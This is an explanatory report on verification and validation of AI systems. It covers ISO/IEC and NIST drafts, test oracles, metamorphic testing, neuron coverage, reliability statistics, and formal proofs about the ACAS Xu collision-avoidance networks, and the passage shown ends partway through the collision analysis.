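# Verification and validation analysis of AI systems, their components and their interaction with the external world

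## What it means to verify and validate an AI system

Engineers verify and validate a system before anyone relies on it. Verification is checking that a component or system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that a system meets its users' needs in the setting where they use it. Both terms come from general engineering and mean the same thing when a system contains AI, according to Pullum in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK. The work is harder with AI because a learned model takes its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. Its makers often cannot state the right output for every input, and a slight change in an input can change the output radically.

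### The loop

The model is only one component of an AI system. A component is a part with defined inputs and outputs, such as a camera, a neural network, a controller or a tool. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects, including people.

Take a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera turns the scene ahead into an image. A neural network, the learned component, turns the image into an estimate of whether a vehicle stands in the way and how far off it is. A controller, which is ordinary software, turns the estimate into a brake command, and the brakes slow the car. The car is now in a new place at a new speed, and the driver behind may have reacted too, so the next image is different. In symbols, with one step for each image:

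*aₜ = c(f(h(sₜ)))* and *sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)*

Here *sₜ* is the state of the car and the road at step *t*, *h* is the camera, *f* is the network, *c* is the controller and *aₜ* is the brake command. The function *g* describes the physics of the car and its surroundings, and *wₜ* is anything the makers do not control, such as the grip of the road or another driver's actions.

Suppose the requirement is that, at 50 km/h, the system must command full braking when a stationary vehicle is 20 metres ahead. Engineers run a thousand approaches on a dry track, and the system passes verification because the command comes at 20 metres every time. On dry asphalt the car slows at about 7 metres per second squared, so it stops in about 14 metres, with 6 to spare. On a wet, worn road the same tyres might manage only half that deceleration. The stopping distance would then double to 28 metres, and the car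 would hit the stationary vehicle at about 26 km/h. Every component would still have met its requirement, but the requirement was wrong for that road, and more runs on the dry track would not have revealed this.

Verification and validation also require different knowledge. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline that the US standards institute released for comment, takes its definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000. A supplier can verify a product against the client's specification without knowing much about the client, but validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will use the product.

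### Claims about a component and claims about the loop

An open-loop property is a claim about a component's output for a given input, ignoring the output's later effects. For the network, such a property is that for every image *x* that meets condition *P*, the output *f(x)* meets condition *Q*. A closed-loop property is a claim about the system and its environment over time, where each output affects the next input. For the car, such a property is that from every starting state in a stated set, and for every sequence of disturbances *wₜ* within stated limits, no later state *sₜ* is a collision. Unlike the open-loop property, which involves only *f*, this one also depends on the camera, the controller and the physics.

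A network can therefore score well on open-loop claims whether or not the car hits the obstacle. Suppose the network misses the stationary vehicle in 15 of the 90 images from three seconds of driving, which gives it an accuracy of 83%. At 50 km/h the car covers just under half a metre between images. If the misses are scattered, a controller that brakes on the first detection inside 20 metres starts braking about half a metre late at worst. If all 15 come in a row as the car passes the 20-metre mark, it starts braking 7 metres late, which is more than its margin, and hits the obstacle even on a dry road.

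Any such claim holds only under stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. The makers of the braking system could make their claim hold by requiring earlier braking or by restricting the domain to dry roads. The restriction looks easier, but then someone or something has to establish that the road is dry. A runtime monitor could do this, by checking the assumption during operation and triggering a fallback when the assumption fails.

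Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen even when the system stays within its stated domain. For example, the roads, weather and speeds may all be as specified, but a new shape of delivery vehicle has come onto the market. Pullum notes that the behaviour of an AI component is questionable where its training data do not cover the operational space, and that there is no strong guarantee of when a data set is large enough. Even a larger data set is not sufficient if the extra data come from the same few conditions.

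Deploying an AI system can itself change the conditions it was tested in. ISO/IEC (2025) give the example of self-driving cars, which developers have tested in traffic made up mostly of human drivers. As more self-driving cars join the traffic, it changes, and it becomes harder to know in advance what the correct result of a test should be.

### The ISO/IEC draft and its three methods

That example comes from a draft technical specification, ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, which covers AI components and their interaction with non-AI components. ISO/IEC registered the project in November 2022 as TS 17847. DIN, the German standards body, gives the same start date under the current number on its page *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*. Voting on a final draft ran from 18 July to 12 September 2025. ISO/IEC sent the text back to the committee in October and registered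 a revised draft, 42119-3.2, for formal approval on 6 February 2026.

The document does not seem to have been published since. ISO lists the revised draft as under development, and BSI, the British standards body, also lists it as a draft on its project page, *PD ISO/IECCDTS 42119-3*. The account below is based on the July 2025 text, which the committee may have changed in revision.

In that text ISO/IEC use "analysis" for three families of method: formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

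Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a model of the system has a stated property. ISO/IEC describe four steps: engineers write the property precisely, build an abstract model of the system, run a verification tool on the model, and then keep monitoring the real system for compliance. In one of their examples, a network that classifies photographs must still output "dog" for any image slightly darker or lighter than a reference picture of a dog. To check this with a constraint solver, engineers encode three conditions as formulas: the image lies within the allowed range of brightness, the output is what the network computes from that image, and the output is something other than "dog". If no set of numbers satisfies all three conditions, the property holds for every image in the range, including untested ones. If some set does, it gives the engineers a counterexample.

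Abstract interpretation and model checking can also produce proofs. Abstract interpretation tracks ranges or categories of values instead of exact numbers, so it can handle larger networks but sometimes fails to prove a property that is true. Model checking explores the states that a system can pass through and returns the path to any violation it finds, but there can be too many states to explore. ISO/IEC want a method to be sound (it never reports a property as holding when it does not) and complete (it always succeeds in proving a property that holds). They expect a compromise for deep networks because exact verification is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. NIST considers formal verification of large models "not generally achievable".

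Even a perfect proof establishes only the claims expressed in its formulas. The dog proof concerns images close to one photograph. We need other evidence to show whether the camera will deliver such images and whether users needed a dog detector.

Simulation runs the system, or a stand-in for it, in a closed loop with a model of its surroundings. ISO/IEC recommend it for machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, partly because early trials on real roads are dangerous and partly because rare or hostile situations are hard to stage there. It also works when engineers cannot inspect a component's internals, as is common with bought-in models. It provides evidence about closed-loop behaviour, which a proof about the network alone cannot.

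A simulation covers only the runs its users choose and the world they model. Pullum lists unknown variables, human behaviour and the right level of detail among the open difficulties of modelling an environment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for grasping space debris. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force, and tested the robot both in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Farrell and colleagues also describe an underwater vehicle for following pipes and cables, whose engineers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and, separately, aspects of the whole closed loop.

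Evaluation, as ISO/IEC uses the term, is the broadest and most varied family of methods. It includes benchmark scores, tables of correct and incorrect classifications, methods for explaining a model's outputs, user acceptance, and monitoring for drift after release. An annex covers calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Evaluation can show how a system performed on a sample of cases or what a group of users thought of it, but not that a property holds for every input. Its results apply to new cases only to the extent that the sample resembles them. NIST adds that the results hold only for a limited time, because the environment changes and some models keep changing too.

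### Where testing belongs

ISO/IEC write in the draft that analysis "complements but does not involve testing". Testing has its own document, Part 2 of the same series, which ISO/IEC published in November 2025. The draft does not fully separate the two, since its list of evaluation methods includes "user acceptance testing" and its aims for formal methods include bias testing.

Other sources divide these terms differently. Pullum treats testing, formal methods, simulation and experiments as parallel approaches to verification and validation. NIST uses evaluation as the umbrella term. It treats verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as one way to carry out an evaluation, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Engineers can easily misunderstand each other because "evaluation" covers all of these activities for NIST but is only one of three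 categories for ISO/IEC.

From here on, this report uses "analysis" and "evaluation" as ISO/IEC defines them, and uses "verification and validation" to cover both analysis and testing, as Pullum does. Real projects mix analysis and testing freely, and a road trial can overturn a conclusion from a simulator.

### From the parts to the whole

A more important disagreement is over how far engineers can check a system part by part. Pullum treats the AI element as a subsystem to be checked, along with its interfaces, like any other. NIST is more doubtful, because a large model's behaviour is hard to predict, and so is its effect on systems built on it. Components that work well in one evaluation may also do worse in deployment, where people interact with them differently. A model's developer may never learn how resellers and customers apply it, and the customers who know the setting lack the developer's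 technical insight.

The positions are closer than they look, because Pullum too counts it as an unsolved problem to reason about combined parts when no complete specification exists for each. Checking by parts is legitimate, but a conclusion about the whole then needs more than the results for the parts. Engineers often set out the full argument in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Whatever form it takes, it depends on a chain of five premises, and a system may still work on most days when one of them is false, as the braking car does in dry weather. These are the premises to look for in each of the cases that follow:

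1. **The requirements are right.** This is the premise that failed on the wet road, and it is mainly a matter for validation.
2. **Each component meets its own requirements.** Most proofs and accuracy figures for a neural network bear on this premise and no other.
3. **The parts combine as assumed.** If the controller works only when the network never misses more than two images in a row, an average accuracy of 83%, or even 99%, does not settle whether the two fit together.
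4. **The environment is as assumed.** The system stays within its operational design domain, the data it meets resemble the data behind the evidence, and other people behave roughly as its makers expected.
5. **The evidence is sound.** The simulator resembles the road closely enough for the claim at hand, the proof tool has no relevant bug, and the test cases were not the ones on which the developers tuned the system.

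## How this differs from testing ordinary software

In the braking car, a programmer wrote the controller, and a training procedure fitted the network to examples. Testers have decades of practice with components like the controller. They can look up the right answer for each test, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and measure how much of the code their tests have run. They can also let one input stand for many similar ones, expect the same input to give the same output each time, and retest only what a change could have affected. All of these methods are harder to apply to a learned component, and some are impossible.

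### The missing oracle

A test oracle is the source a tester uses to determine the correct result, such as a specification, a formula or a person. The controller's specification requires full braking at an estimated distance of 20 metres or less, so a tester who enters 19 knows the controller should brake fully. The network has no such rule. Its makers trained a network because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stationary vehicle. *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a guide to testing AI-based systems, describes this test oracle problem as the main challenge in the field.

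The usual substitute is a set of hand-labelled images. Labels cover only the images someone has collected, and they can be wrong. The testing specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines "ground truth" as the value on the label, whether or not it matches the real-world value.

Another substitute is a second version of the system. In back-to-back testing, testers give two versions the same input and investigate when the outputs differ. Pei and colleagues did this for neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017), altering images until one of several similarly trained networks disagreed with the rest. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, but the networks may also agree because they share a mistake. Even separately written programs share mistakes. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*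 describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same data have a further reason to share mistakes.

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a right answer by checking a relation between the outputs for two related inputs. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe two tools that apply it to driving. DeepTest transforms road images for networks that predict a steering angle, and DeepRoad redraws a road scene in rain or snow. If *f(x)* is the steering angle for image *x*, and *r(x)* is the same scene in rain, a tester might require that

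*|f(r(x)) − f(x)| ≤ 2°*

Suppose the network steers 3 degrees left on the dry image and 9 degrees right on the rainy one. The tester can tell that it has failed without knowing the correct angle, so 10,000 unlabelled images can become 10,000 tests.

This is only a partial answer, because a network that makes the same steering error on both images passes. The alteration may also change the correct output or leave the image without one. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering labels. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) rejected swapping the positions of words in text, because "I saw a man with a telescope" does not mean "I saw a telescope with a man". They used synonyms, changes of tense and repetition instead.

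A relation that suits one component may also be wrong for the whole system. Rain should not change the braking network's estimate of distance, but the car must brake earlier when the road is wet. A tester who required the whole car to behave identically in rain would approve the design that hit the obstacle on the wet road.

### Requirements, code and coverage

Engineers can trace the controller's 20-metre requirement to one comparison in its code, which they can review and test directly. No particular line of the network's code corresponds to its requirement to detect vans. The code performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and what distinguishes a van from a bridge is spread over a very large number of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can trace the requirement to the vans in the training data and the test set, which shows that the developers addressed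 it, but not where or whether the network implements it.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyze. The difficulty comes from machine learning in particular. Ladkin thinks standard verification and validation can mostly be applied to older symbolic AI, such as systems that reason with explicit rules.

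Structural coverage is the share of a program's structure that a set of tests has exercised. The simplest version counts lines of code, and a stricter one counts the branches at each decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical software, is stricter still. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the controller brakes if it has a detection *and* the distance is at most 20 metres. In the first test both conditions are true, in the second only the detection is false, and in the third only the distance condition is false. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would expose the mistake. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would cover both branches but miss the mistake.

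A typical image network has almost no branches, so a single image can run nearly every line of its code. Engineers could reach full code coverage with one test without learning how the network handles vans.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is one of the network's small units, which combines several inputs into one number. For a set of tests *T* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

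*NC(T, t) = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / (all neurons)*

The share of neurons that tests activate varies widely between networks and sets of tests, unlike code coverage. The 10,000 test images of a standard collection of handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. Other researchers added variants of this measure. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reviews six measures, including a version of MC/DC for networks.

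The meaning of a high coverage score is less clear for a neural network than for ordinary software. Running more branches of a program exercises more of its logic, but *NPC* (2022), which proposes a measure based on paths through a network, points out that nobody had shown the same for activating more neurons.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on eight networks, of which four read handwritten digits, two classify small photographs and two predict steering angles. They generated tests with two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image slightly until the network gets it wrong. They added a term to each algorithm's objective to favour more even activity across the neurons of a layer, which usually raised coverage. Varying the weight on this term and other settings produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each.

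They then asked whether test suites with higher coverage provoked more wrong outputs, looked more natural according to two standard scores, and drew a more balanced range of outputs from the network. For each quality they examined 64 correlations and counted those of 0.7 or more as strong.

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
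|---|---|---|
| Provokes wrong outputs | 2 | 33 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Draws balanced outputs | 3 | 21 |

Both strong correlations with wrong outputs came from one ten-layer digit network under one of the attacks. A similar network with five layers had weak negative correlations at the same settings.

Another experiment suggests why the outputs became less balanced. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits resemble an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

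The experiment's design puts neuron coverage at some disadvantage. The term added to raise coverage competed with the attack's own aim, and average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the term's weight rose. Some of the harm may therefore come from this way of raising coverage rather than from coverage itself. But Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, and their evidence supports that warning.

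Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to repair the measure by basing it on how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that the new measure's score can fall as tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same photographs 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

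Ren and colleagues tried old and new coverage measures on language models such as BERT and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless noise did. Coverage was better at detecting variety. In 30 of 33 configurations, it rose as expected when a test set gained more examples and then new categories. It also helped a little in generating tests. Random alterations produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts, compared with 1,604 to 1,815 when one measure guided the alterations and 2,045 when three guided them together. Coverage may therefore help testers notice that a test set is too narrow, but a high score is poor evidence that a network meets its requirements.

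### Similar inputs, repeated runs and local changes

Testers of ordinary software group inputs that the program should treat the same way, then try a few from each group, especially near the boundaries. For the controller's distance rule, testing 19, 20 and 21 metres may be enough, because the code makes a single comparison and 12 metres takes the same path as 15.

Sorting images into "vans by day" and "vans by night" gives no such assurance. A tiny change to a correctly classified image can make the network confidently misclassify it, and researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. Finer classes based on neuron activity do not solve the problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found that adversarial examples are common throughout such classes, while natural examples are sparse. A proof like the one about the dog photograph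 can show that a network treats all inputs in a region alike, but it applies only to that region.

Whether repeating a test gives the same result depends on the system. A trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image. Many language models generate text partly at random, so testers need to measure a pass rate over repeated runs, especially when the model acts as an agent. A network that keeps learning while in use is even harder to test. Ladkin describes a NASA project in which a network let pilots control an MD-11 airliner by engine thrust alone. The network kept adapting during flight, so tests before take-off could not establish how it would behave at landing.

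The effects of a change are also harder to trace. When a programmer edits the controller, tools can list the code that depends on the edited line, and testers can concentrate on that code. Retraining the network on more examples of vans may alter every weight, which might improve its detection of vans but worsen its detection of motorcycles. Testers have no list of dependencies to show them where to look, so they have to repeat the full set of tests after each update, including updates to models already in use, as in the hospital case below.

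### A matter of degree

Much ordinary software lacks a full specification too. Nobody has a list of correct outputs for a weather simulation or a search engine. Metamorphic testing was developed for ordinary programs. For example, a tester who cannot check a value of sin(*x*) directly can check that it equals sin(π − *x*). Programs that run several tasks at once can behave differently from one run to the next, and a small edit can break distant code.

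Coverage measures have limits in ordinary software too. Kim and colleagues consider full coverage impractical in traditional testing, because some coverage goals are impossible to satisfy and others are not worth the effort. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that code coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness.

The differences in oracles, coverage and repeatability are therefore partly a matter of degree, while the difference in traceability is closer to one of kind. When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, write down the missing requirement and correct the code. When a network fails to detect a van, its developers can add more examples of vans to the training data and retrain it, but they usually cannot locate the fault or be sure that retraining has changed nothing else.

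### What a run of passed tests shows

Since a network offers so little to inspect, its makers rely more on the number of tests it has passed. Suppose that every use of a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failure, and that one result does not affect another. The probability that *n* tests all pass is then

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If this number is at most 0.05, a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass all *n* tests no more than one time in twenty. After *n* passes and no failures, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. The number of tests they need is

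*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

For *p* = 0.001 this comes to 2,995 tests. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. A single failure raises the number for *p* = 0.001 to about 4,700. If the developers respond by retraining the network, the result is a new function, so they must start counting again.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

A few thousand tests are practical for many products, but aircraft systems have much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli use the example of a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. By the formula above, testers would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, which is more than three million years. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, and one failure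 would still be weak statistical evidence.

They also consider several ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, they calculated from their model that 23 faults would have to be removed, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another is to run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the Knight and Leveson experiment is evidence against independence, and proving independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

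Testing faster than real time can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could reach the target in 1.32 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. Someone must also judge whether each output was correct, so the oracle problem remains.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's argument, which rules out testing only as a way to establish extremely low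 failure rates.

All three works concern software in general, so this limit of testing is not specific to AI. But makers of critical software can supplement their tests with other evidence, such as code reviews, traceable requirements and MC/DC. This evidence is weaker for a learned component, and Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is itself controversial. The gap that testing leaves is therefore harder to fill for a neural network.

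### Two premises that usually fail

Even at modest rates, the formula requires independent tests drawn from real use, and testers seldom have either.

Test results are not independent when the tests resemble each other. At 30 images a second, 3,000 consecutive images cover 100 seconds of one drive. A network that recognises a van in one image will probably recognise it in the next, so 3,000 passes may provide little more evidence than a few separate approaches to a van.

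Sampling fails when test conditions differ from those in real use. Suppose the braking system fails on one approach in 10,000 by day and one in 50 at night, and 30% of real approaches happen at night. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. If engineers run 3,000 independent approaches, all by day, the system has a 74% chance of passing every one. If it does, they would report a failure rate below 0.1%, although the true rate is about six times that limit.

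Tests that are good at finding faults make this worse if engineers count them in the same total. Adversarial images, boundary cases and most metamorphic tests are deliberately unlike a random sample of real use. They can reveal faults that random sampling would take years to find, but the formula does not apply to their results. Driving on public roads is closer to sampling from real use, though it has its own limits, discussed in the case of Waymo's taxis.

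### What carries over

Most of an AI system is still ordinary software. The car's controller and the code that prepares its camera images have requirements, branches and repeatable outputs, so testers can test them in the usual way. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 builds on this by requiring tests of AI systems to follow the processes and documentation rules of the existing software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Familiar tests, such as those for installation, compatibility and disaster recovery, also still apply.

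Engineers use risk to decide what to test. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each problem is, and choose a response to each. For the braking car, they would test the model to check whether the network misses vans, and test the connection between components to check whether the controller reads metres as feet. Some risks need a response other than testing, such as a contingency plan.

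ISO/IEC keep the four usual levels of testing, which run from single units of code through integration and the whole system to acceptance by users. Between unit and integration testing they add two more:

- **Data quality testing** examines the data behind the model, for instance whether they represent the conditions of use.
- **Model testing** checks whether the trained model performs acceptably in its intended context, including whether it is biased.

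A system with several models needs both levels of testing for each model. Unit testing applies to the code underlying the model, where structural coverage still makes sense. ISO/IEC consider it essential to repeat the original model tests periodically after release.

Validation means checking that a system meets users' needs, but in machine learning "validation data" are the examples that developers use to compare candidate models. Developers then judge the final model on separate test data. A good score on validation data therefore does not show that the system meets users' needs.

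## Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu): proofs about the network and about the flight

A proof can cover every input in a range, rather than the single input covered by a test. Much of the research on proofs about neural networks has used the same example, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from other traffic. Researchers proved several properties of these networks in 2017. In 2022, others found flights in which an aircraft followed the networks' advice perfectly and still came within 500 feet of another aircraft.

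### A table compressed into 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because that much memory could be a problem for certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

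These networks were proposed as a compressed version of the table used in an early prototype. The results below apply to the networks, not to that table or to any version of ACAS Xu in service.

The system works from seven quantities. Five of them are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, its speed, and the speed of the system's own aircraft (the "ownship"). The other two are the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. The designers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the first five quantities as inputs and has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. It gives a score to each of five advisories, and the lowest score wins:

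- clear of conflict, which means no turn is needed
- weak left or weak right, a turn of 1.5 degrees per second
- strong left or strong right, a turn of 3 degrees per second

The system chooses again every second, after both aircraft have moved. This makes it a loop like the braking car's, with the networks as *f* and the motion of the two aircraft as *g*.

### How to prove a property of a network

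Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This function leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

*h₁ = ReLU(x)*, *h₂ = ReLU(−x)*, *y = h₁ + h₂*

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is *y* ≤ 1. The requirement holds because *y* is the absolute value of *x*.

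The simplest version of abstract interpretation tracks an interval for each neuron. As *x* runs from −1 to 1, *h₁* and *h₂* each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because the calculation ignores that *h₁* and *h₂* depend on the same *x* and cannot both be 1. The method is sound, since the real output always lies inside the computed range, but this example shows that it is not complete.

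One remedy is to split the problem on the sign of *x*. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h₂* is 0 and *h₁* is at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h₁* is 0 and *h₂* is at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1. These two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

Another remedy is to bound each ReLU with sloping lines instead of fixed limits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves *y* ≤ 1 without any split. On larger networks the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds, so the leading tools combine them with splitting.

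Constraint solving, the method used for the dog photograph, searches for a violation instead. Here the solver looks for numbers that satisfy the three equations, the limits on *x* and the condition *y* > 1. Each neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods can solve those exactly. Here there are four cases:

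| *h₁* | *h₂* | Possible values of *x* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| on | on | 0 only | 0 |
| off | off | 0 only | 0 |

No case allows *y* > 1, so the property holds. If the requirement had been *y* ≤ 0.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as *x* = 0.95. With exact arithmetic and enough time, this method is sound and complete.

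Checking every case can take too long, because two neurons give four cases and *n* neurons give up to 2*ⁿ*. For the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good solver can rule out most cases without examining them, especially when the range of inputs is small, because fewer neurons are then undecided. If *x* runs only from 0.5 to 1, for example, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so there is nothing to split. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved the NP-hardness mentioned earlier by showing how to turn a standard hard logic problem into a question about a ReLU network.

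### Reluplex and its ten properties

Reluplex is a constraint solver that delays splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. The solver stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on the two-neuron network above, asking whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives a *y* of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every variable at 0 and raises *y* to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises *h₁* to 0.5. Now *h₁* doesn't match its input, which is still 0, so the solver raises that input to 0.5, and *x* with it. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which is consistent with *h₂* = 0. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found a solution, *x* = 0.5,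 without a split.

In the experiments, Reluplex split a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the neurons, the tightened limits often settled the rest. Katz and colleagues compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, and no other solver answered more than three.

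They then checked ten properties that they expected the networks to have:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advisory is a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
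| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: the advisory is a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
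| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

The solver proved the property in 130 of 171 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. For property 8, the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. For property 2, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the expected property. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away.

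Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. For one situation, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input would change it. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

Rounding errors could make the proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues showed that the method is sound and complete in theory, but their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. This makes a wrong result less likely, but they state that it does not guarantee soundness.

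Proving a property such as property 3 can fall far short of proving that the flight is safe. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, the ownship is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder is approaching at 960 or more. The distance between them shrinks by at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet to the side. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Property 3 is a reasonable check that the network has not learned something absurd, but a safe system would have had to act much earlier. Katz and colleagues recognised this limitation and suggested combining their method with another to check that following the advisories does avoid collisions.

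### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the closed-loop system to determine whether two aircraft that start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) can ever have a near mid-air collision. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis covered ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

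Their assumptions were deliberately favourable to the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and turns at exactly the advised rate.
- It follows each advisory immediately.
- The sensors make no errors.

A real system would have to cope with manoeuvring intruders, delays and noisy sensors. Bak and Tran reasoned that it should at least be safe when none of these complications is present.

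They avoided the difficulty of analysing the networks by rounding. If the positions, speeds and headings are rounded before they reach the network, there are only finitely many different inputs, and a computer can run the network on each one that matters. The size and design of the network then make no difference to the method. To reduce the number of inputs further, Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

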